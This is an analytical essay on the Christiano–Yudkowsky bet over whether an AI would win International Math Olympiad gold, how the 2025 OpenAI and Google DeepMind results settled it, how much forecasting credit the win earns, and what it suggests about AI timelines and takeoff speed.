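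In early 2025, traders argued in the comments on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* about how the market should be settled. One wanted to run OpenAI's newest model on the 2024 problems and settle within a week. Another replied that the model couldn't qualify because it came out after the 2024 contest. Christiano said he would now judge only by the 2025 contest and expected Yudkowsky to agree. Another trader complained that the rules favoured yes, because only one of the two men had to say yes.

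Yudkowsky was less specific when a trader asked how likely he was to rule on difficult cases. He said the debate had been fairly noticeable and he expected the two of them to "figure out how that settled from our own viewpoints", and hopefully write it up in enough detail for the market to use.

Christiano then explained in a comment how he would judge the result. He would concede or claim victory depending on whether there was a credible public announcement that an AI built before 15 July 2025 had solved enough of the 2025 problems to win gold. Only fully correct solutions would count. The AI could write its proofs in a formal language or in ordinary mathematical prose. If it used prose, it could draft many proofs but had to pick one for grading.

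He explained how he would apply the limit of four and a half hours. If a company reported how long its AI took on each problem it solved but not how long it spent on the others, he would assume the AI had divided its time equally among the problems it hadn't yet solved. For example, if it solved problem 4 almost at once, it would have had two and a quarter hours for each of the other two problems that day, so a two-hour solution would count but a three-hour one would not. If a company said nothing about time and its method seemed to benefit from enormous amounts of computing, he would assume it had gone over the limit.

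"Built before the contest" meant that the developers had written the software, the computers existed, and somebody had chosen which version to enter. Developers could not try a hundred versions, or make a hundred attempts of four and a half hours each, and report whichever won, but they could split their computers among a hundred approaches and let an automatic rule choose between them. Separate companies could each make an attempt, and one success would be enough. He would give a company the benefit of the doubt if it made its attempt less than a week after the contest and there was no clear sign that it had changed the system after failing.

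He also expected companies to grade their own results and would accept their conclusion if it looked defensible. He didn't want to quibble over whether a solution deserved six points or seven.

Christiano said he had been predicting the "built before the contest" version of the deadline and hoped that both the bet and the market would use it. He would have said 10 per cent instead of 8 if people could attempt the 2025 problems until the end of the year. If Yudkowsky claimed victory based on such an attempt, Christiano wouldn't love it but wouldn't think it crazy, because they would have been predicting different events. He invited Yudkowsky to say how he would judge it, but as far as the public record shows, Yudkowsky didn't settle the point before the contest.

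### Gold in 2025

By 12 July 2025, a few days before the contest, the Manifold price had fallen to 45 per cent. Traders had raised many doubts that spring. One posted a study in which leading language models scored under 5 per cent on the contest that helps select the American team. Another thought that AlphaProof couldn't do combinatorics, had been lucky with the 2024 problems, and would struggle to cut its solving time from three days to the four and a half hours allowed per session.

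OpenAI announced on 19 July that one of its models had won gold (Willison 2025, *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, weblog post). Google DeepMind announced its own gold two days later. Both models solved problems 1 to 5 and failed on problem 6, scoring 35 out of 42 (Willison 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*), which was exactly the cutoff for gold.

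Unlike AlphaProof, both systems were large language models that read the official problems and wrote proofs in ordinary prose. Google used a version of Gemini that explored several lines of reasoning at once. It had trained this version partly on theorem-proving data and given it good solutions to earlier problems, along with general hints about Olympiad questions. OpenAI said its model was general-purpose, was not built for the Olympiad, and had no tools or internet access.

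The IMO's coordinators marked Google's solutions, and its president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed the score. OpenAI chose three former medallists, who each graded its proofs and then agreed on the marks. It also published the proofs, so others could check them. Some readers found their clipped style almost impenetrable, but nobody seems to have found an error serious enough to lose the model its medal.

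OpenAI's announcement also started a dispute about its timing. Companies that had cooperated with the IMO had agreed to delay announcing their results so that the students could enjoy the attention. OpenAI was not part of that agreement, and said an IMO board member had asked it only to wait until after the closing ceremony, which it did. OpenAI therefore announced first, but the timing did not affect its score.

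Chance affected the result in more than one way. Evan Chen, a coach of the American team, rates the difficulty of Olympiad problems, and Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses his ratings to describe the contest:

| Problem | Field | Chen's rating | Result for both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | Solved, with a lot of algebra |
| 2 | Geometry | 20 | Solved by long calculation |
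| 3 | Number theory | 25 | Solved by the usual human route |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | Solved by the usual human route |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | Solved by the usual human route |
| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | Not solved |

An Olympiad usually has two hard problems. This one had one extremely hard problem and five that Chen rated at 25 or lower for difficulty. Only one other Olympiad since 2000 had five problems rated that low. The easier problems helped the models, but they also helped the students, whose scores raised the gold cutoff to 35 points. A model that solved four problems would have missed gold, as AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry did in 2024.

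The models approached Problem 1 very differently from a person. The problem involves a set of lines that must cover a triangle of points. A student can see that one of the lines has to run along a side of the triangle, and can remove that side to leave a smaller triangle of the same kind. Chen's solution does this in one sentence. Epoch AI found that the models needed paragraphs of algebra for the same step, and suggested that they have nothing like human spatial intuition.

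The mathematician Terence Tao urged caution about comparing AI results with the students'. He pointed out that a team leader could raise scores enormously by giving students several days, rewriting the questions, letting the whole team work together or handing in only the best of six solutions. The leader could also quietly withdraw any team that did badly. Tao said he wouldn't comment on results from companies that had not disclosed their methods in advance.

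This matters less for the bet than for comparing models with people. Christiano had explicitly allowed an AI to run many approaches at once and choose the best proof, and one company's failure would not have cancelled another's success. The bet does depend on some things that only the companies know, such as whether they made repeated full-length attempts. But official graders marked Google's entry, and both companies said their models kept to the time limit.

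Other groups reported similar results. Harmonic, a smaller company whose AI writes formal proofs, also solved the first five problems. Huang and Yang reported in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* that they reached gold level by prompting leading models to check and correct their own work. Epoch AI noted in August that nobody had independently verified an early version of this result, which used Google's publicly available Gemini 2.5 Pro. The result would probably have failed Christiano's test, because Huang and Yang developed their method after the problems were public. If OpenAI and Google had failed in July, the two men would have had to argue about evidence of this sort.

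### How the bet was settled

The Manifold price was around 40 per cent just before OpenAI's announcement, according to a commenter on *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* (2025). It jumped to 93 per cent afterwards, and the market later resolved to yes. A commenter on Christiano's original post reported that Christiano had confirmed the result. The two models had met the stricter deadline, so it no longer mattered whether Yudkowsky's wording allowed attempts until December.

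Some copies of the Manifold page include the line "resolved Dec 9", sometimes with "N/A" (not applicable), which readers could mistake for the outcome of the bet. The line comes from a version of the market that offered cash prizes. It already appears in copies of *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* from spring 2025, so it can't refer to the July contest.

A real-money market on nearly the same question, *AI wins Math Olympiad in 2025*, shows how much the wording mattered. Its rules left the decision to the IMO Grand Challenge and the Artificial Intelligence Math Olympiad, a separate prize competition. Some "yes" shares sold for a tenth of a cent per dollar of payout, most likely because traders expected neither body to declare a winner, whatever Google and OpenAI had achieved. Christiano and Yudkowsky avoided this problem by dropping the rule about open release and judging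 the result themselves.

The median forecast for the first AI gold medal moved from 2043 in July 2021 to 2029 a year later and 2026 in July 2024, according to a series quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025). Yudkowsky's 16 per cent was well above the Metaculus figure in 2021, but he still thought the AI would most likely fail. He won because he gave success a higher probability than Christiano did, though both considered it unlikely.

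Christiano's guess about how an AI might win was also wrong. He had mainly worried that a more traditional theorem prover would succeed in a year when 28 points were enough. Instead, language models won in a year that required 35 points. But four of the five problems they solved were in algebra, number theory and geometry, where he had expected machines to do best, and the fifth was easy.

Christiano's separate claim about the hardest problem held up. In 2024, problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, so his rule made problem 3 the hardest, and DeepMind's systems didn't solve problem 3. They did solve problem 6, which would have counted under a simpler rule if they had done it within the time limit. But problem 6 was a functional equation, which asks for every function that meets a given condition, and Christiano had said from the start that many of those would be easy for machines.

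In 2025, problem 6 was combinatorics, so neither exception applied and it counted as the hardest problem. The task was to find the smallest number of rectangular tiles needed to cover a 2025 by 2025 grid except for exactly one square in each row and column. The answer is much lower than the obvious guess of 4,048, and none of the language models found it. OpenAI said its model knew it didn't have a correct solution.

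No AI was a serious contender in 2022 or 2023, so the event Christiano had given a 4 per cent chance didn't happen in any of the four years. He gets little credit for this because Yudkowsky never gave a probability for it. Still, *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* treats the overall result as not clear-cut, since much of Christiano's doubt had been about the hardest problem.

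## How much credit a won bet earns

Under the rule Christiano set out in 2022, the gold medal earned Yudkowsky one bit of epistemic credit, though Christiano soon agreed that an observer shouldn't simply apply this rule.

### From two probabilities to one bit

Suppose an observer trusts both men equally and wants a single forecast. She averages Yudkowsky's 16 per cent and Christiano's 8 per cent and gets 12. Once she knows the result, she uses Bayes' rule and multiplies each man's weight by the probability he gave to what happened. An AI won gold, so she multiplies Yudkowsky's weight by 0.16 and Christiano's by 0.08. Only the ratio of these probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, matters, and it is 0.16/0.08 = 2. The weights move from 1:1 to 2:1, so Yudkowsky now counts for two-thirds of her average instead of half.

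The base-2 logarithm of that ratio gives the credit in bits, so this win earns 1 bit. Bits are convenient because they add up. A second win like this one would bring the total to 2 bits and the weights to 4:1, and a third would bring them to 3 bits and 8:1.

If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 0.92/0.84 = 1.095 in Christiano's favour. That is 0.13 bits, which would have moved the weights to roughly 52:48. Yudkowsky stood to gain about eight times as much credit as he could lose because he bet on an outcome that both men thought unlikely.

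One reader of *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* checked the arithmetic by treating it as a bet in which each man starts with 1,000 units of play money. If a gold medal is to leave Yudkowsky with twice as much as Christiano, Christiano has to lose 333, leaving 1,333 against 667. The reader set the odds at 9 to 1, so Yudkowsky risked 37. Without a gold medal, Christiano would have finished ahead by 1,037 to 963, a ratio of 1.08. At the observer's probability of 12 per cent, Yudkowsky would risk 45 and the ratio would be 1.095, the same as before.

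Christiano suspected that Yudkowsky would want more than a factor of two in credit for a gold medal, and more than he would get if the probabilities had been two-thirds and one-third. The rule gives Yudkowsky one bit in both cases, but with two-thirds against one-third he would also have lost a full bit if no AI had won gold. If he had named 30 per cent, he would have earned 1.9 bits from the gold medal and lost 0.4 bits without one.

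The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting accuracy, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. Yudkowsky scored (1 − 0.16)² = 0.71 and Christiano scored (1 − 0.08)² = 0.85. Both did worse than a forecast of 50 per cent, which would have scored 0.25, though someone who always forecast 50 per cent would do poorly over a long series of unlikely events.

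### What the bet could have shown

An observer can also calculate, before the result, how much they should learn from a bet on average. If Yudkowsky's 16 per cent was right, he could expect to gain 0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13 = 0.05 bits. If Christiano's 8 per cent was right, he could expect to gain 0.92 × 0.13 − 0.08 × 1 = 0.04 bits. The most likely result was no gold medal, which would have changed almost nobody's mind.

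Five bits of evidence would move an observer's odds from 1:1 to 32:1, which is enough to settle most arguments about whom to trust. She would need about 100 independent bets like this one to expect that much evidence. In 100 such bets, Yudkowsky expects 16 events to happen and Christiano expects 8, so Christiano would come out ahead if 11 or fewer happened. There would be about one chance in nine of that even if Yudkowsky's figure were exactly right.

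If one forecaster gave an event a two-thirds chance and the other gave it one-third, a bet on it would yield a third of a bit of evidence on average, so 15 such bets would provide as much as 100 Olympiad bets. Unfortunately, the two men had found no disagreement that wide about the next few years.

### Why an observer should move less

Christiano's post originally said that if the two men started with equal weight, Yudkowsky should have twice Christiano's weight after winning, and Christiano should have 1.1 times Yudkowsky's if he won instead. A commenter objected that this didn't follow from the bet. He would use something like 1.05 for a Yudkowsky win and 1.005 for a Christiano win, updates about a twentieth as large, particularly since neither man seemed to have put much effort into the question. He also wanted to consider more than the yes-or-no result, giving Yudkowsky more credit for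 a gold medal in 2022 than for one in 2025.

Christiano answered that his numbers were what a mixture of experts would produce, which averages several people's forecasts and reweights them as results come in. But he basically agreed that the numbers were unreasonable as advice. He moved the passage to a footnote and later replaced it with a remark that it would be reasonable not to update much either way. An observer has other evidence about both men, and it overlaps with this bet. She also wants to know whose model of AI is right, whereas the bet compared what Christiano and Yudkowsky each came up with in a few hours of thinking.

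If Christiano had stopped at his initial 4 per cent, he would have lost two bits. If he had gone on from 8 to 12, he would have lost only 0.4. His loss could therefore have varied this much with the time he spent on old exam papers, even if his opinion of AI stayed the same. The commenter's 1.05 looks a little low, but it is closer to the truth than 2.

 What would justify a figure near 2 is a forecast that either man had derived carefully from his view of AI, and neither had.

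The credit also depends on how the bettors chose the question. Suppose Bob gives a probability of 8 per cent to each of 100 events. Half have a 4 per cent chance and half have a 12 per cent chance, so his forecasts are right on average. Ann knows which is which and bets only on the likelier ones. She expects six of those 50 events to happen, while Bob's forecasts imply four. She deserves credit for knowing more about those 50 questions, but an onlooker would be wrong to conclude that Bob's forecasts are generally too low. This is an example of adverse selection, in which a person who lets an opponent choose the questions tends to face the ones he has misjudged.

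Yudkowsky had picked the Olympiad in much this way. Christiano listed adverse selection among the hazards of such bets in a comment on Jotto999's *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (2022). He said anyone who agrees to a bet quickly can assume he has missed reasons against his position. He also expected people to taunt the loser more readily than the winner could boast, so both men might end up worse off. He wrote in the same thread that the result would be "mostly noise", though not entirely. He made these points in May 2022, three years before he lost, so they weren't an excuse for losing.

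The choice of question also decided which side each man took. Yudkowsky pointed out that they had arrived at the Olympiad only after he had named several things that seemed likelier on Christiano's view than on his own, such as ordinary good programmers earning $10 million a year or somebody spending $10 trillion to train one AI model. Yudkowsky was the sceptic about those, but none would resolve in time. In the one bet they could settle, Christiano doubted a near-term achievement and Yudkowsky allowed for it. Winning a single bet of that kind can't show whether a forecaster has a good model of AI or is just generally ready to believe that surprising things will happen.

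More bets would help only if they were independent. In January 2017, the economist Bryan Caplan, who had never lost a public bet, announced on his blog a new one with Yudkowsky. One reader commented that he could bet ten economists of the Austrian school, who tend to worry about inflation, that the dollar would avoid hyperinflation until 2030. He would win ten times, the reader said, but have no right to boast, since all ten bets would depend on the same outcome. Another reader thought Caplan's real skill was finding people willing to make bad bets, which is another case of adverse selection.

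### Other forecasts of the same medal

In the summer of 2022, a few months after Christiano's post, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a much larger comparison, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, climate change and nuclear war. They answered 172 questions and tried to persuade each other. By mid-2025, 38 questions had resolved, and the institute scored them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

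One question in the tournament asked when an AI would win gold at the Olympiad. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, reports that superforecasters gave the actual outcome a 2.3 per cent chance and the specialists gave it 8.6 per cent. The comparison with the bet is rough because the tournament wrote its own question, but it suggests that Christiano, who lost the bet, was not alone in thinking the outcome unlikely.

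| Forecaster | Probability of gold | Brier score | Bits relative to Christiano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.95 | −1.8 |
| Christiano | 8% | 0.85 | 0 |
| Tournament specialists | 8.6% | 0.84 | +0.1 |
| Yudkowsky | 16% | 0.71 | +1.0 |
| A commenter on Christiano's post | 30% | 0.49 | +1.9 |

Christiano did about as well as the specialists and much better than the superforecasters. Yudkowsky beat him, but by a smaller margin than Christiano beat the superforecasters. The commenter who said 30 per cent did better than everyone else in the table, but he is included because he turned out to be right. With enough readers, someone will usually have given a high number, so picking that person out afterwards is also a form of selection.

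Correlated bets earn less credit than independent ones. Three more of the tournament's questions concerned language models' scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension. Specialists gave the actual results probabilities of 21.4, 25 and 43.5 per cent, and superforecasters gave them 9.3, 7.2 and 20.1 per cent. Multiplying the four likelihood ratios, including the one for the Olympiad, gives about 65 to 1 in the specialists' favour, or six bits. That would be very strong evidence if the questions were independent. But language models improved faster than most people expected, which probably explains most of the specialists' advantage on all four questions. In that case, the specialists earned perhaps one or two bits.

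Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that was not statistically significant. The specialists were less accurate than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median specialist $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and specialists 0.60 million.

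The specialists expected more technical progress than the superforecasters did in both fields, but they were closer to the truth only in AI. The groups of specialists presumably had different members, so this isn't one person's bias. Perhaps people who work on a technology expect a lot of it, and AI was the one that met those expectations. Scoring only the AI questions would have given the specialists much more credit for judgement than their whole record supports.

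Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the median didn't beat trend extrapolation. This is only mildly encouraging for Christiano's way of forecasting, because many of the questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and the simple rules do well on those.

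The institute compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of how likely various catastrophes were by 2100, and every correlation was close to zero. This is its most discouraging result for anyone hoping to use short-term bets to decide whom to trust about the long term. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that even after four months of discussion, neither specialists nor superforecasters had materially changed the other side's views.

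These are early results from 38 questions, and more will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and specialists 9 per cent. As with the Olympiad bet, the possible credit is lopsided, since a yes would earn the specialists about 3.2 bits and a no would earn the superforecasters about an eighth of a bit.

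### Does Yudkowsky have a track record?

People were arguing about how much credit Yudkowsky deserved long before the Olympiad result. In spring 2022, Metaculus forecasters moved their estimated arrival date for a weak form of AGI much earlier, partly in response to Gato, a DeepMind system that could handle both language and games. Yudkowsky mocked them on Twitter for moving slowly in a direction he had foreseen years earlier. He had also told Christiano that events had favored his views over those of the economist Robin Hanson, whom he debated in 2008 about whether AI would take off suddenly.

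Jotto999 compared this to a financial pundit who keeps warning of trouble, refuses to say when, and claims credit whenever the market falls. In his view, a real track record consists of forecasts registered in advance, worded clearly enough that everyone can agree on the outcome, and stated as probabilities. It also needs enough forecasts to rule out luck or cherry-picking. The Olympiad bet does well on the first three requirements, but a single bet can't meet the last. Yudkowsky had said he feared his stated probabilities would be worse than his intuitions. Jotto999 replied that people get better at stating probabilities with practice, and that Yudkowsky couldn't know how good his intuitions were without testing them.

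In the comments, Yudkowsky defended himself by claiming a successful prediction. In April, he had asked what the Metaculus forecast would look like in three more years, implying that it would move again, and a month later it did. Eli Tyre replied that if the forecast had stayed put, Yudkowsky could have said he was only asking a question. Another commenter said that a five-year drop at some point in three years was a safe guess, and put its probability at 80 per cent. The median for general AI then went from 2036 in July 2022 to 2043 in September, and later came back to 2038. When a forecast swings that much, predicting that it will move earns very little credit.

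One Metaculus forecaster explained that Gato had moved his forecast from 2034 to 2026 because the question required a single system to do several unrelated things, and he had doubted that anyone would bother to build one. So part of the change that Yudkowsky mocked was about what laboratories would choose to do, and didn't necessarily reflect a new opinion about what AI could do.

Scoring the debate with Hanson was no easier. Hanson had expected AI to make use of CYC, a database of facts that people entered by hand, well before it could use ordinary human writing, and language models proved him wrong. Christiano agreed that Yudkowsky had the better of the debate overall, but thought he looked bad on one of its central claims, that a small group could quickly take over the world with AI, since AI projects now cost billions of dollars. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, where they were arguing,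 answered that small teams had built OpenAI's best models. Ten months later, someone counted almost 300 contributors listed for GPT-4, and Habryka accepted this as evidence against his claim. Each point was sensible, but nobody had said in 2008 how much each would count.

Rob Bensinger thought Jotto999 was asking too much, because Yudkowsky had said that one Metaculus estimate was wrong, and a physicist can say the same about a question in physics without first winning a forecasting tournament. That seems right for a single estimate, but a claim to predict better than other people needs a record. Christiano replied that Yudkowsky had made that claim many times and treated it as a reason to dismiss other people's arguments.

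Yudkowsky's critics can also choose examples selectively. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a post from June 2022, argued that his record was worse than people assumed. Its author later explained that the examples came from reading old papers, blog posts and mailing lists, and conceded that this affects how representative they are. Someone who searched the same material for successes could presumably have written a more favorable post.

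Yudkowsky's older bets are easier to score. Commenting on Caplan's announcement in 2017, he said that he had made two bets of several thousand dollars each in 2016 and lost both, one against Donald Trump winning the presidency and the other against AlphaGo beating the Go champion Lee Sedol. Both times he had sided with the superforecasters of the Good Judgment Project, a research programme on forecasting.

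Yudkowsky later recalled that superforecasters had given AlphaGo about a 20 per cent chance of winning and that he hadn't disagreed. A reader found that two public forecasting sites had stood at about 65 per cent just before the match. Yudkowsky answered that those sites were open to everyone and that he had meant the superforecasters. If he did believe 20 per cent, a forecaster at 65 earned 1.7 bits against him, more than the one bit he won from Christiano on the Olympiad nine years later. The 1.7 bits can't simply be subtracted from that one, because his credit against Christiano depends on what Christiano would have said about the AlphaGo match. Yudkowsky also says that he changed his mind after AlphaGo, and he now cites it as a case of superforecasters failing to see a jump coming.

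## What the Olympiad result says about takeoff

The gold medal can be read as evidence for a fast takeoff. Yudkowsky, who expects a fast takeoff, gave an AI gold medal a higher probability than did Christiano, who expects a gradual one, and in 2025 two AI systems won gold. On that reading, an event supports whichever view made it more likely, so a fast takeoff must now be more likely than it seemed before.

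Nobody seriously disputes the medal, and the argument's rule about evidence is Bayes' rule. But the argument treats the probability Yudkowsky gave as if his view of takeoff implied it. The medal supports a fast takeoff only if gold by 2025 was more likely in a world heading for a fast takeoff than in one heading for a gradual takeoff.

### Where the two probabilities came from

Neither man based his estimate on his view of takeoff. Yudkowsky thought the Metaculus forecast looked too low, and Christiano reached his estimate by going through old Olympiad problems. One commenter on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* wanted to take Yudkowsky's side of the bet, but for what they thought were different reasons.

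A forecaster could have expected gold because they expected steady progress. If in 2022 they had plotted language models' scores on mathematics tests and found that the extended line reached Olympiad level in 2025, they would have given gold a higher probability than Yudkowsky did and earned more credit for the forecast, without believing in sudden jumps.

### The updates Christiano planned

In February 2022 Christiano wrote that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30 per cent to 50. He wrote that it might also raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 (roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did) from 25 per cent to about 40.

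Raising his probability of a hard takeoff from 30 per cent to 50 if an AI won gold means going from odds of 3:7 to 1:1, which implies he thought gold was 7/3, or about 2.3, times as likely if a hard takeoff was coming as if it wasn't. He gave gold 8 per cent overall, which works out at about 13 per cent if a hard takeoff was coming and 6 per cent if it wasn't. For transformative AI by 2040, the odds go from 1:3 to 2:3, so gold was twice as likely if it was coming by then. If no AI had won gold, his probability of a hard takeoff would have fallen only from 30 per cent to about 28. He offered the numbers as rough guesses, so the exact ratios don't matter much.

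His reason was that gold would suggest that social facts and engineering effort, rather than the slow, smooth scaling of machine learning, limit takeoff. Presumably he meant that if an AI won gold far ahead of schedule because somebody had finally tried hard, similar effort might produce other large gains, and AI abilities could jump whenever people made that effort.

The models' success only partly fits this story. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, the researcher Alex Wei says that OpenAI's core team had three people and spent a couple of months on the final push. Many of their colleagues were sceptical at first. That sounds like engineering effort by a small group. But the team relied on OpenAI's larger groups for training and running models, and part of their method was to let the model think for hours instead of seconds. Google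 reached the same score in the same contest with a somewhat different method. Several well-funded companies reaching the same result at about the same time is closer to what Christiano expects of a crowded field.

Christiano also thought a gold medal would support Yudkowsky's claim that the future is hard to predict. He believed he could see the next few years clearly enough to be surprised by gold, and that if he was wrong, his forecasts in general were probably too narrow. This part of the update holds up well because it doesn't depend on how the models won, and because it concerns the difference between flat and narrow forecasts that had made it so hard for the two men to find a bet.

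He had also said beforehand that if an AI won gold in only some of the four years and never solved the hardest problems, he would change his mind in the same direction but by less. An AI won gold in one of the four years and failed on problem 6, so by his own rule his estimates should have stayed below 40 and 50 per cent, though he didn't say how far below.

### What the bet left untested

In the same post, Christiano gave reasons why the result would be uninformative. He called the bet mostly a test of one intuition about a field he had never worked in. He thought that he and Yudkowsky were optimistic about similar methods for proving theorems by computer, so the result wouldn't settle any deep disagreement about intelligence.

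He also said there was almost no trend to extrapolate, so the medal is hard to read as a defeat for trend extrapolation, because Christiano hadn't extrapolated anything. His guess about which old problems a strong theorem prover could solve was an inside view. Yudkowsky started from a published forecast and adjusted it upward. That is closer to the procedure Kahneman recommends, although the forecast was other people's opinion and not a record of past cases.

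The bet also didn't test Christiano's claim that progress is continuous in crowded fields, since few people had worked on theorem proving and little money had gone into it. Theorem proving wasn't valuable enough to test his expectation that people will invest heavily in economically important uses of AI before anything drastic happens. He said plenty of other questions would bear on these claims, but that he and Yudkowsky hadn't been able to find one they disagreed about.

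His list is hard to reconcile with his plan to move from 30 per cent to 50. If the result had so little to do with continuity, investment or the nature of intelligence, it should not change anyone's estimate of takeoff by that much. The list seems the better guide, since he gave a separate reason for each item and only a "maybe" for the 50 per cent.

In his early 2025 comment on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano attributed his error more to the speed of progress in AI mathematics than to having overestimated the problems' difficulty. That makes it a real surprise about AI and not just a mistake about mathematics contests. But the progress was near the 90th percentile of his expectations, and a good forecaster should see progress that fast about one time in ten. The surprise was also about how much AI improved in four years, and that improvement could have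 been perfectly steady.

### Whether the 2025 contest showed anything new

Epoch AI argued soon after the contest that it had taught people little about AI's progress in mathematics, mainly because of bad luck with the problems. Evan Chen had rated none of them between 25 and 50 for difficulty, so the contest could show only that the models' ability lay somewhere in that gap. He rated problem 6 at 50, a rating he has given to only two other problems since 2000, so the models' failure to solve it ruled out only extremely rapid progress.

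Earlier systems had already solved problems as hard as the five that the models solved in July. In 2024, AlphaProof solved a problem rated 40 for difficulty. In May 2025, Google announced that Gemini Deep Think had solved a problem rated 30 from that year's contest for American students. Epoch AI had said in March that weaker models, which did badly in that contest, already had much of what they needed to solve that problem.

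Models that anyone could use also did fairly well on the Olympiad itself. MathArena, a site that tests AI on new competition problems, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro four tries at each problem. For each try, the model wrote 32 solutions and chose the best by comparing them in pairs, which helped a lot. It solved problem 3 and earned substantial partial credit on problems 4 and 5.

Problem 3 is usually one of the hardest, but more than 15 per cent of the students solved it in 2025, the highest share for a problem 3 in ten years. The 2025 problem is about functions that satisfy a divisibility rule for all positive whole numbers. Trying prime numbers in the rule is an obvious step, and it makes the whole problem much easier.

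Epoch AI did find one real gain, in reliability. Each model could submit only one solution to each problem, and all five of its proofs had no logical gaps. A computer can't check a proof written in ordinary prose, though experts largely agree on what makes one valid. A model that can judge its own work in such a field might also do so in others.

Several people thought the important news was which kind of system had won. thebayesian (2025), in *thebayesian's Shortform*, wasn't surprised that Google DeepMind won gold, since the problems were easy and its specialised 2024 systems might well have done it too, but was quite surprised that a general reasoning model had done it in the way OpenAI described. Greg Burnham, who had written about the contest beforehand, said he hadn't expected language models to improve at proofs so soon. According to an excerpt in *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal*, he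 had given AlphaProof a 70 per cent chance of gold, almost all of which came from the chance that the contest would have at most one hard combinatorics problem. The contest did turn out that way, but the systems that won gold were language models.

Both readings can be right. Epoch AI was asking how hard a problem AI could solve, and the answer hadn't clearly changed. Burnham was surprised by a method that doesn't need a formal language, and most of the work people do can't be expressed in one.

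It was less certain how well OpenAI's method would carry over to other work. One commenter on the announcement doubted that mathematical proofs were a good example of a hard-to-check task, because in principle someone can translate a proof into a formal language and check it by computer. A model might have learned to do something like this internally, which wouldn't help it with tasks that nobody can formalise. The same commenter would have expected this performance from training bigger models harder, and thought it a bad sign for AI progress if OpenAI had needed a breakthrough.

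### Gradual or abrupt?

Whether the path from silver in 2024 to gold in 2025 looks smooth depends on what one measures:

| Measure | Comparison | Gold medal systems, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Score at the Olympiad | 28 of 42 (DeepMind, 2024) | 35 of 42 |
| Chen's rating of the hardest problem solved | 40 (AlphaProof, 2024) | 25 |
| Time taken | Up to three days on one problem (DeepMind, 2024) | Four and a half hours for three problems |
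| Share of the points at the 2025 Olympiad | 31% (Gemini 2.5 Pro, one try) | 83% |

The AIs' score rose by one problem, which looks gradual. The hardest problem they solved was easier in 2025, but only because that year's contest had no problems with a difficulty rating between 25 and 50. The time they took fell sharply, although DeepMind's earlier systems and the 2025 models worked so differently that a ratio of their times wouldn't mean much.

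The last row looks most like a jump, and it compares models from the same month. But Gemini 2.5 Pro was a public product making a single attempt, while OpenAI ran many lines of reasoning at once and let its model think for hours. MathArena narrowed the gap considerably by spending more on computing, so at least part of the jump comes from a difference in budget. OpenAI hasn't disclosed enough to show how large that part is.

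The change from silver to gold also exaggerates the improvement. The 2024 systems were one point short of gold, so a small gain could have been enough. If the 2024 cutoff had been one point lower, people might have called that year the breakthrough, at least until they noticed that the systems had taken up to three days on some problems.

Progress looks smoother over a longer series of tests. Wei ordered the tests that language models had mastered by how long the best human solvers take per problem. Grade-school problems take about 0.1 minutes, a harder set called MATH takes one minute, an American competition called the AIME takes ten, and the Olympiad takes about 100, so each step is about ten times longer than the one before. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes a mathematician, David White, who thought that models were solving 90-minute problems right on time, judging by a chart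 of the length of tasks AI agents can complete.

This is the sort of smooth measure that Yudkowsky had said people can always find after a jump, and Wei published his list after the result was known. White's chart is better evidence because it existed before the contest. But few traders seem to have trusted it, since the Manifold price had fallen below even odds by the time of the contest.

People closer to the work were surprised too. In 2021 Wei's doctoral adviser asked him to forecast AI's score on the MATH test by July 2025. Wei said 30 per cent and thought everyone else was too optimistic. When he joined OpenAI, he still thought a gold medal in 2025 was very unlikely. About two months before the contest, another OpenAI researcher told Wei's colleague Noam Brown that the team had no real chance. The researcher said he would gladly take two-to-one odds against the team, which implies a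 probability below a third, but he didn't because he didn't want to bet against colleagues.

Surprise doesn't show that progress was abrupt, though. Someone who expects a quantity to double every year will keep being surprised if it steadily doubles every four months. AI took about three and a half years to go from OpenAI's theorem prover of early 2022 to Olympiad gold, roughly the pace both men expected for new fields. The record looks like fast but fairly continuous progress, although two contests are very little evidence of a trend.

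### Sooner is not the same as more suddenly

The medal is more direct evidence about timelines than about takeoff. An AI reached a difficult goal earlier than most forecasters had expected, so other difficult goals may also come earlier. Christiano's shift from 25 to 40 per cent for transformative AI by 2040 is an update of this kind. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, by July 2025 many people already gave about 40 per cent to dates like 2029.

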